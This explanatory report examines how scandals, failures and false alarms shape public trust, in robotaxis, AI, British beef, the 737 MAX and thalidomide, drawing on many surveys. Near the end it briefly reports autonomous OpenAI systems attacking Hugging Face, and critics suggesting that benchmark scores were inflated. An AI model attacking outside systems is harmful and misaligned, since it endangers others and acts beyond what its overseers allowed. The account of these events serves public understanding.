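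Waymo's presence in a city doesn't seem to be enough to build trust if few people there ride with it. Waymo also operates in Los Angeles, but *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that just 9% of the county's residents considered driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating for any form of transport in the survey. Only 5% had used a driverless taxi in the previous year, compared with 28% who had used services such as Uber. The same residents were more likely to consider driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime (23%) than taxis with a driver (17%). The 16% of supporters among GrowSF's respondents who said driverless cars were safer than ride-shares may have partly meant this kind of safety.

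Another 30% of the supporters in San Francisco said the cars were safer than human drivers. *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (Hawkins, 2026) cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers do. Waymo made the comparison itself, and Jeffrey Tumlin, San Francisco's former transport chief, has long questioned such reports. If the figure is even roughly right, people who choose a human driver because they fear a crash in a Waymo are making a mistake. But Waymo's data are available nationwide, so they can't by themselves explain why opinion improved in San Francisco and not elsewhere.

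Cruise's removal would have mattered more in San Francisco than in places that had never seen its cars. The city's count of odd incidents fell from 200 in August 2023 to 10 in November, soon after Cruise left. Fewer robotaxis were on the road, but Julia Friedlander, who handles self-driving car policy for the city's transport agency, thought it reasonable to believe that Waymo's cars had also been driving better than Cruise's. She added that no regulator received enough data to be sure. Residents who saw fewer stalled cars had good reason to be less hostile. Some of the change in the city's attitudes may therefore be a response to better robotaxis on average rather than renewed trust in the same ones.

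The available polls can't separate the effects of Cruise's departure from those of two more years with Waymo, since the two overlapped. A poll in early 2024, when Cruise had gone but few residents had ridden in a Waymo, would have helped.

A country's wariness of driverless cars may also have little to do with scandals. Neither the Uber crash nor the Cruise scandal happened in Britain, but 73% of Britons are uneasy about driverless cars, according to YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*. About the same share of Americans, 71%, told Bishop's colleagues at the Pew Research Center that they would be uncomfortable. Britons have heard about the American accidents, so they aren't a clean comparison group, but people can apparently be this wary without a scandal at home. One reason, according to Slotkin (2026) in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human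 Carnage*, is that most people believe they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver doesn't impress them.

Trust also depends on the stakes. In a 2026 study by J.D. Power, a market research company, 54% of consumers had high trust in self-driving vehicles for picking up food, but only 31% did for transporting children. People who give such different answers want stronger evidence before they use the technology for something more important, but they are not rejecting it outright because of its past.

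### Waymo's failures in 2026

Waymo's own mistakes have since tested the recovery. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of its cars stopped in intersections because they couldn't handle the traffic lights being out. In April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected water on the road that might be too deep, slowed down, but still drove in. The water swept it into a creek, and the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles. Waymo's cars also drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times that spring, according to Hawkins.

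The Chronicle published its favourable poll a month after the flood recall, so these failures hadn't turned San Francisco against the cars. Nationally, YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* finds that Americans' impression of the company worsened in 2026, though more of them would consider using it. More people may have a practical use for Waymo's taxis now that the company serves more cities.

Waymo's trouble with school buses is a more direct test of trust in its safety claims. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights, but Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past. Schools in Austin, Texas, recorded 19 violations, including one in which the car moved off while a student was crossing in front of it. Waymo said it had updated the software in every affected vehicle by mid-November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School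 Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. The same regulator has been investigating Waymo since January over a car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of Waymo's fleet. When software repeats an error across thousands of cars, people have good reason to hold one car's failure against the others. They can also reasonably doubt the next repair Waymo announces until someone else has checked it, even if its cars are safer than human drivers overall. Waymo replies that it has not received a ticket involving a school bus since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). A later fix may have worked, but those eight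 months also included the summer holidays, when few school buses were on the road.

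## What repeated surveys show about trust in AI

Pollsters could compare opinions of self-driving cars before and after crashes with known dates. There is no single comparable event for AI in general, but pollsters have now asked about it for long enough to check the claim's starting premise, that the public trusts AI too much.

Nearly all of these surveys track trust across the public as a whole, not in particular people. If trust falls from 31% to 27%, perhaps 4% of people lost trust, or perhaps 20% lost it while 16% gained it. Researchers would have to question the same people again to find out which happened. Pew and Gallup draw their respondents from standing panels, so some people have probably answered more than once, but the published results don't show how any individual's answers changed.

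The wording of survey questions also affects the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that recruited people at random. In Pew's and Gallup's surveys, which offered a middle answer, only 9% chose the positive answer. In a Quinnipiac poll that asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but the gap between 9% and 34% shows that it is risky to infer a trend from polls that ask different questions.

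### Whether Americans ever overtrusted AI

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a survey run with Bentley University. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026, still above its 2023 and 2024 levels. With samples of about 3,000, chance rarely produces a difference of more than two or three points, so the rise in negative views is clearly real and the fall in trust probably is too.

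Americans were wary of AI at first, then grew somewhat more trusting and then less so, whereas the claim about overtrust assumes that trust starts high. Even when trust peaked in 2025, about seven in ten Americans had little or no trust in businesses' use of AI.

Pew's series goes back further. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports how Americans feel about the growing use of AI in daily life.

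| Main feeling | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concern | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More excitement | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |

Almost all of the increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, as millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time. The same thing happened in other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes an annual Ipsos survey of about 30 countries, in which the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has barely changed since. The countries surveyed vary from year to year, and in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", so neither series is perfectly consistent. But both suggest people became warier when capable AI arrived, before they had much time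 to overtrust it.

Most people's excitement about AI before 2023 wasn't overtrust. In 2021, only 18% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI, and few of them could have relied on chatbots that hadn't yet been released to the public.

These surveys can't rule out overtrust, because they don't measure how often people think AI is right. Someone may believe that AI is bad for society but still accept whatever a chatbot says about a rash. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 20% of American adults use chatbots for medical advice. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring trust in the answers. In November 2025, half of Americans and 80% of daily AI users had at least some trust in information from AI. Whether that is too much depends on what they ask and how well they check the answers. Jones and colleagues found that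 people often accept wrong answers when nobody points out the errors. So many users may have overtrusted AI, even though the public as a whole doesn't seem to have.

### The young adults who changed their minds

Americans under 30 fit the claim better than the public as a whole. In 2023, 30% of them told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, ten points below the figure for all adults. That share fell to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, eight points above the figure for all adults. The share of under-30s who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in one year, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

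In most of the earlier evidence, people who started out more trusting lost more trust after a failure but still ended up more trusting than others. Here the group that began with the more favourable view ended with the less favourable one, as the claim predicts.

Many young adults must have changed their minds between 2023 and 2026, because turnover in the 18-to-29 age group can't explain the change. About a quarter of the group turned 30 in that time, and younger people took their place. If everyone who stayed in the group had kept the same opinion, about 98% of the newcomers would have to think AI does more harm than good to bring the total to 47%.

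It is harder to say that young adults had overtrusted AI, or that a scandal changed their minds. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75%. This was the largest increase of any age group, but the share was still below the 79% of all adults who expected the same. A YouGov (2026) poll in May found that young adults were more likely than older ones to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on. Someone who can't find a first job because employers use AI has a reason to resent it even if it has never given them a wrong answer.

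Young people's opinions also depend on what they are judging. In NORC's survey, 55% of adults under 30 had at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 42% of people aged 30 to 44. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, found that Generation Z trusted AI brands least of any generation and millennials trusted them most. The age groups don't match exactly and the surveys were about five months apart, but young Americans may well trust a chatbot's answers more than they trust the company that makes it.

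### Rising use and falling trust

Meanwhile, Americans were using AI more. Gottfried and colleagues report that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the question slightly. Morning Consult found a similar rise, from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026.

Laughlin also tracks net trust in ten AI brands, meaning the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. The average rose from 6.2 points in early 2025 to 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Use and trust therefore rose together for most of 2025 and diverged only afterwards. On a separate question about AI in general, the share of Americans who didn't trust it at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026.

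Repeated surveys cast some doubt on the idea that people come to trust AI simply by using it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, since 80% of daily users had at least some trust in AI's information, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. Between April and November 2025, the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%. If the differences in trust came entirely from use, this increase in use should have raised the share who trusted AI's information by seven or eight points. NORC asked about trust only in November, so we can't tell whether that share rose. But Americans' expectations of what AI will do to society hardly changed between August and November, when 54% thought it would make society worse.

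People who already trust AI are more likely to try it, which probably explains much of the link between use and trust. As AI spreads, new users are likely to be more sceptical than the first ones, so average trust among users can fall even if no one becomes less trusting.

People can also have good reasons to use something they don't trust. About 38% of employed Americans use chatbots for tasks at work, where a manager may expect it. Searching for information is the most common use, and a wrong answer often does little harm if the person checks it. Far fewer people use chatbots for emotional support or advice (10%) or companionship (4%).

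The hot stove effect should be weaker among sceptics who keep using AI than among people who don't use it at all. Non-users are also the most distrustful. In NORC's survey, 43% of people who had never used AI had no trust at all in its information, compared with 2% of daily users. If distrust outlasts its cause, it is most likely to do so among non-users.

AI use may not keep rising, either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed Americans twice in 2026 about how often they used AI. The share who answered "never" rose from 16% in February and March to 21% in June and July, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Students and office workers may use AI less in summer, so it would take another year of surveys to tell whether people are giving it up.

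### Confidence in the product and in its maker

Gallup found that between 2023 and 2026, Americans became less likely to think that AI is worse than people at driving a car (down seven points), giving financial advice (down six) and giving medical advice (down five). Most of the shift was towards thinking that AI does these jobs about as well as people. Americans on the whole still believe AI does worse at every task Gallup asked about in both years, including driving, where some robotaxis now appear to be safer than human drivers.

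Views of what AI can do improved, and trust in the businesses using it fell in the last year, but the survey dates don't match closely enough to prove that the two moved in opposite directions. Gallup's comparison doesn't show how opinions of AI's ability changed after 2025, and trust in businesses was slightly higher in 2026 than in 2023.

The international figures are better evidence because they cover the same years. In the Ipsos surveys, the share of people who said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 54% in 2023 to 59% in 2025, while the share who trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data fell from 50% to 48%. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed its participants in three waves, found a larger contrast. Over time, participants rated AI as more reliable but their data as less safe with it.

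In Morning Consult's survey, 31% of Americans agreed that AI companies make information easier to access. Only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about their products' limits and risks, and 12% that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy. These results fit the model in which a better product does little to restore belief in its maker's honesty, since improving the technology wouldn't directly address these doubts about the companies and their leaders. The survey doesn't show that any scandal caused the doubts, though, and people may hold similar views of large companies in every industry.

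### What moved opinion in 2025 and 2026

Laughlin notes that trust in AI brands began to fall during a run of bad headlines in late 2025. Companies attributed layoffs to AI, leading chatbots were involved in mental-health and privacy incidents, and deepfakes spread. If trust fell because of the chatbot incidents, that would support part of the claim. But layoffs are a different kind of bad news, because a company that replaces its staff with AI is implying that AI works.

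Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust fell for seven of the ten brands, most of all for xAI (5.5 points), but rose six points for Google's Gemini. If people were holding one chatbot's failures against all the others, Gemini should have lost trust too, unless something else outweighed the effect. People may distinguish between AI companies as they did between Cruise and Waymo, or Gemini may benefit from Google's reputation. Many Americans also have no opinion of these brands that could worsen. On average, 58% didn't know or had no view when asked about one of them.

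Other countries provide a rough comparison because people there use the same chatbots. Net trust in ChatGPT fell over the year by 1.4 points in the United States, 3.1 in Canada and 6.5 in Australia. It rose by 4.6 in Britain, 4.5 in Germany and 9.9 in India. In Japan, ChatGPT and Gemini each gained more than 15 points in their share of users, and trust rose as well. The product's faults were presumably similar everywhere, so they can't by themselves explain why trust fell in some countries and rose in others. But news coverage of the incidents, people's use of AI and the state of the economy may have differed between countries.

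Worry about jobs explains more of the American pattern. Gallup found that expectations of job losses rose in the same year that trust in businesses fell, and both changed sharply among young adults. But the timing doesn't match perfectly, because the share of Americans who told YouGov (2026) that AI would reduce the number of jobs was essentially the same in February 2026 (63%) as in September 2025, even though trust in AI brands had been falling for months. Worry about jobs also doesn't always lower trust in AI. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about jobs across 37 countries, while Morning Consult finds trust in ChatGPT rising in most of the countries it tracks.

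Politics has changed who trusts AI. Pew asked Americans about their confidence in companies and in the government before and after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025. The table shows the shares with little or no confidence, grouping independents with the party they lean towards.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
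| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |

The figure for companies was 59% both times, but only because the parties moved in opposite directions. A scandal at an AI company should have lowered confidence among at least some people in both parties. The Washington Times (2026) describes a similar split in the Axios Harris poll of companies' reputations and links it to an administration that favours AI and lighter regulation. Part of Democrats' distrust of AI companies may therefore be distrust of the politicians who support them.

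The change in brand trust after October 2025 also differed by party. Morning Consult's average fell from above 12 to 7.4 among Democrats but stayed near 18 among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited in June 2025. A year later, according to Roser, the shares were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats.

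But politics can't explain everything. In Gallup's survey, Republicans remained the most trusting group, but their trust in businesses fell the most between 2025 and 2026, from 41% to 35%. Pew's figures don't contradict this, because they compare only 2024 with 2026 and wouldn't show a rise and fall in between.

People also object to data centres for reasons unrelated to whether AI works. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses. By October, data centres had become prominent in major election campaigns, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). A single poll can't show whether data centres helped to lower trust the previous autumn. But more accurate models won't raise trust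 among people who blame AI companies for higher electricity bills.

### Surveys around a scandal

None of these surveys isolates the effect of an AI scandal on trust. Two kinds of study could do so much better. One would survey the same people before and after a scandal, and compare those who had trusted AI most with those who had been wary. The other would use a survey that was under way when a scandal broke, and compare people who happened to answer just before the news with people who answered just after.

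Morning Consult may already have the data for the second kind of study, because it surveys people about AI brands every day in more than 40 countries. Its report groups the answers by month and quarter, so it can't separate the effect of an incident from that of layoffs announced in the same month. Daily figures could show whether trust in one chatbot fell within days of an incident, whether trust in rival chatbots fell too, and how soon it recovered. They wouldn't show whether overtrust made the loss of trust worse unless someone had measured what people expected of the chatbot before the incident.

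Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a rougher before-and-after comparison for warnings about AI. In its September survey, which followed recent warnings about rogue AI agents, 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, little changed from 55% in March. People may have thought the warnings concerned future systems and not the chatbots they already use. Other news in the six months between surveys may also have hidden an effect.

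### Support for independent standards

In the same September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. Some 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Quinnipiac's question mentioned the slowdown, which makes the result more convincing, since many people agree with almost any proposal that has "safety" in it. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety.

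Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Many were open to AI handling particular tasks, but most didn't want it to do so without human oversight.

People can want AI companies to be overseen without trusting whoever would oversee them. Quinnipiac's question didn't say who would set the standards or check that companies met them, and Americans have little faith in the federal government, the most obvious candidate. In Morning Consult's survey, people who said the federal government couldn't be trusted to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who said it could by 28 percentage points, compared with 14 points for AI companies. In the Ipsos surveys, which asked more directly about regulation, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate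 AI responsibly. That was the lowest share in any of the 30 countries, compared with 54% overall and 81% in Singapore.

RealClearPolling cites Fox News polling in which 39% of Americans were confident in 2023 that the federal government could regulate AI properly, and 36% were in 2026. Because confidence was already low in 2023, a failure of AI oversight probably didn't cause the distrust. Even an overseer with no record on AI may therefore start with little public trust, and so have less to lose if it declared a system safe and the system then caused harm.

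## Safety assurances and warnings that proved wrong

People can be harmed if they are wrongly told that a product is safe, or take needless precautions if they are wrongly told that it is dangerous. Either mistake could make them less willing to believe the next statement, even a correct one. Governments have made both mistakes often enough for researchers to study what followed.

### British beef before 1996

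"Mad cow" disease, or bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), destroys the brains of cattle. Vets confirmed the first British cases at the end of 1986. For most of the next decade, the government routinely assured people that beef was safe and that there was no evidence BSE could pass to humans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, fed his four-year-old daughter a beef burger to show his confidence in beef, as The Irish Times' *Avoiding a health scare led on to a national tragedy* recounts. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that ten young people had caught a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, probably from BSE. The variant has killed 178 people in Britain.

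Officials had some grounds for their assurances. The government had ordered slaughterhouses to remove the cattle parts most likely to be infected, such as the brain and spinal cord, and officials believed the rest was safe to eat. But the BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, found that some statements didn't mention that beef's safety depended on removing those parts. The public therefore believed that BSE couldn't infect people at all, so the 1996 announcement sounded like a confession. Scientists had changed their view of the risk well before then, but nobody had told the public.

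In the summary that a minister read to the House of Lords, the inquiry blamed fear of panic and described a government "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist overreaction" to a risk that it believed to be remote (Hansard, 2000). According to The Independent, the inquiry cleared the government of lying but criticised a cover-up in the first six months after the discovery. Phillips said that after this period officials concealed nothing but failed to give a balanced picture of the risk. People still felt betrayed. The public cannot easily tell a sincere official who leaves out the conditions on a reassurance from a dishonest one, so a false reassurance can do the same damage as an integrity failure even if nobody lied.

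The campaign also damaged the credibility of scientific advisers and chief medical officers, whom the public might still have believed after it stopped believing ministers. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2003), a commentary on the inquiry, describes a letter in which the government's scientific advisers on BSE expressed "a high degree of confidence" that beef in the shops was safe. The inquiry thought the advisers should have limited themselves to advising the government and not appeared to support the beef market. It also criticised two successive chief medical officers for giving the impression that eating beef carried no risk.

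The inquiry concluded that BSE had also damaged confidence in official statements about risk. This was a judgement rather than a measurement, and beef sales suggest a milder effect. British beef sales fell sharply in the spring of 1996 but recovered most of the loss by the end of the decade. Foreign governments took longer to accept British beef again, and the United States did so only in 2020.

The government's false reassurance about BSE may have done more harm to a different product, the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. In 1998 the doctor Andrew Wakefield published a paper, since retracted, that suggested a link between the vaccine and autism. The government correctly said the vaccine was safe, but the share of two-year-olds in England who had received it fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04, and didn't get back above 90% until about 2012. Commentators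 often suggest that parents disbelieved the government because of BSE. If so, a false reassurance made people slower to accept a true one, as we would expect if early overtrust makes later trust harder to earn. But the publicity for Wakefield's paper could have caused the drop on its own. Almost every British parent had lived through both, so there is no comparison group that would let us separate their effects.

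In April 2000 the government moved food safety from the agriculture ministry, which also promoted farming, to a new Food Standards Agency. In the agency's 2020 survey, about three-quarters of people who knew something about it trusted it to do its job. Evidently, the public could trust a food regulator again after feeling betrayed over food safety. The survey doesn't show how quickly trust returned, or whether the agency would have earned more of it without BSE.

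### The regulator and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2017. As it had long done, the agency delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The plane had a new program, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to know weren't told. The pilots' manual didn't mention MCAS.

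Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Between the crashes, FAA specialists estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but the agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. The next day, the FAA said it saw no basis for doing so, and a day later it grounded the plane too. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

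The clearest evidence of how the Boeing 737 MAX crashes affected trust in the FAA comes from other regulators. Before the crashes, they had largely accepted the FAA's certificates. Afterwards, the European regulator insisted on its own review and cleared the plane in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines didn't resume commercial flights with it until January 2023, though trade disputes with the United States may explain part of that delay. Although the European regulator had lost trust in the FAA, it had engineers who could check whether the repaired plane was safe, which passengers couldn't do for themselves.

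In late 2019, Boeing's own research found that 40% of regular flyers were unwilling to board a MAX. Yet Ryanair, which has since bought more than a hundred of the planes, went on to carry record numbers of passengers. Reliance on the plane recovered, but this is weak evidence that trust did, because most people choose a flight by its price and time, and many never learn what model they are on. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in January 2024, the travel site Kayak said that use of its filter for excluding the plane rose fifteenfold. The filter may have had few users to begin with, but some travellers evidently still knew about the MAX and wanted to avoid it.

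### Thalidomide in America

A scandal can also raise trust in an overseer. In September 1960 a company applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor reviewing the application, thought the safety data were inadequate and kept asking for more, while the company pressed for a decision. In late 1961 doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given doctors tablets as part of its testing.

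President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and in 1962 Congress strengthened the FDA's powers. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in *Reputation and Power*, a history of the agency, that the episode did much to establish its standing with the public. People who learned that thalidomide was dangerous also learned that the FDA had not called it safe. In Britain and West Germany, the drug's dangers counted against the authorities that had let it be sold. So a product scandal need not lower trust in the product's regulator, because the effect depends on what the regulator said beforehand.

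Kelsey was also lucky. Her caution looked like obstruction until birth defects in other countries showed what it had prevented. If every regulator had delayed as she did, nobody would have discovered the birth defects on that scale, and she might be remembered as a bureaucrat who kept a useful sedative from patients. She had been worried mostly about nerve damage, so part of the credit she received was for averting a danger she had not foreseen.

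Thalidomide eventually came back into use. In 1998 the FDA approved it for a complication of leprosy, under strict rules to keep pregnant women from taking it, and it is now also a treatment for a blood cancer. Despite its terrible history, doctors and patients with a serious enough need accepted the drug once the controls addressed the known danger.

### What false alarms do

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz tested whether a false alarm weakens people's response to the next warning, in experiments he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock, cancelled it, and then warned them again. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. The experiments show that false alarms reduce fear, but not whether people would also fail to protect themselves, because the volunteers could do nothing except wait.

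In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads, given a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and advice on whether to salt. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads untreated brought a large penalty if they froze. The researchers varied how often the advice to salt turned out to be unnecessary. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the experiment had 354 participants and provided the first controlled evidence the researchers knew of for a cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. The effect was moderate. People who had seen many more false alarms followed the advice less and made worse decisions, but a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference.

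Stating the probability of freezing helped more, improving both compliance and the quality of people's decisions. A mild morning makes the advice to "salt the roads" look like a mistake, but it is consistent with a 30% chance of ice.

The effect appears larger in casualty data than in laboratory studies. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings proved false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly the difference between a typical area and one with noticeably more false alarms, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other influences on casualties, but they couldn't observe whether anyone had ignored a warning, and false alarms were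 not randomly assigned to areas.

Trainor and colleagues (2015) surveyed people in tornado-prone areas and found that those in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But people's impressions of how often local warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate. Residents who don't know that their warnings are unreliable can hardly distrust them for that reason, so something else about those counties may explain the difference.

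Other studies find that false alarms have little effect. Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed residents of the Carolina coast who had to decide whether to leave ahead of Hurricane Fran in 1996, two months after an evacuation for Hurricane Bertha that many of them turned out not to need. The earlier false alarm hardly influenced their decisions. Residents can follow a hurricane on television for days and judge the danger for themselves, but a siren gives them no such information. In Carnation, a small town in Washington state below a dam, an evacuation alarm has repeatedly gone off by mistake. Nautilus reports that the mayor drives to the evacuation site each time and finds that nobody else has come. One resident said, "I just don't trust it anymore," and that she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

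These findings suggest that false alarms do the most harm when people have no other way to judge the danger. Warnings about AI have this problem, since most people cannot inspect an unreleased model, just as the residents of Carnation cannot inspect the dam themselves.

A warning can be good advice even if it turns out to be a false alarm. Suppose that being caught in the open by a tornado is 20 times as bad as having to take shelter, and that shelter gives complete protection. Sheltering is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a tornado is above 5%. A forecaster who warned people every time the chance was 10% would be wrong nine times in ten but would still be giving good advice. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings in 2008 were false alarms. People who conclude from such a record that the forecasters are incompetent are mistaken, though understandably so if nobody has explained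 the odds.

### Warnings about AI models

In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November. At that point it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Some researchers had objected from the start. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and making the work harder to reproduce.

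GPT-2 is now the standard example for people who think AI companies raise false alarms. OpenAI's statement was more modest than the headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI called the staged release an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right. The warning still looks exaggerated for GPT-2 itself, because little harm followed the release of the full version. It was more accurate about where the technology was heading, since machine-written spam and disinformation are now common.

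In April 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the general public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

Outsiders have questioned several of Anthropic's claims about its Mythos model, mostly those about its general capability. Anthropic had reported that Mythos made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that, taken literally, this means the company would be as well off with its old tools and staff who each did four hours' work in one, which it considers very unlikely. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines the model's jump in test scores and raises the possibility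 that Anthropic optimises for its own benchmarks, which would inflate its results compared with independent tests. These critics aren't hostile to warnings about AI, and Redwood works on preventing the dangers in question, which makes the doubts about the numbers more persuasive.

Others point to the company's interests, since a model described as dangerously powerful also sounds like a good product. When Anthropic published figures in June 2026 on how much AI was speeding up its own work, Tom's Hardware noted that they were unaudited and had appeared days after the company filed to sell shares to the public. Sceptics also remember that in March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months. When the deadline passed, this had not happened across the industry, and no one could yet tell whether the prediction was wrong or only late.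 By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code its engineers merged.

### Dangers that never arrive

Defenders of such warnings reply that an averted danger looks like a false alarm. If Anthropic's restrictions stopped attackers from using Mythos, nothing would have happened, just as if the model had been harmless.

The reply has a sound basis in probability. Suppose people think a warning has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, the chance of harm within a year is 60% without precautions and 10% with them. If it is wrong, there is no harm in either case. After a year without harm, their belief that the warning was right should fall to 29% if no precautions were taken, but only to 47% if they were. People who ignore the effect of precautions will therefore lose far too much trust in whoever gave the warning.

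However, a bad forecaster whose warnings always lead to precautions can use the same argument to take credit for every disaster that doesn't happen. Evidence from where or when the precaution didn't apply settles whether the warning was right. For thalidomide, that evidence came from other countries that had approved the drug. For GPT-2, it came after OpenAI lifted its own restriction in November 2019, and it counted against the warning.

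There has been no equally clear test for Mythos. In 2026 autonomous OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the details shook the field, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The attack made the general danger harder to dismiss, but it involved another company's AI, so it can't show whether restricting Mythos prevented anything.

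### Outside checks on Anthropic

The public would have less need to guess at companies' motives if independent evaluators could examine the evidence. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see the evidence and tell the public what it implies.

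METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had already been reviewing Anthropic's safety claims for a year, with mixed verdicts. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic's February report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. METR expected the company to revise the public version, and published an updated review to cover the changes.

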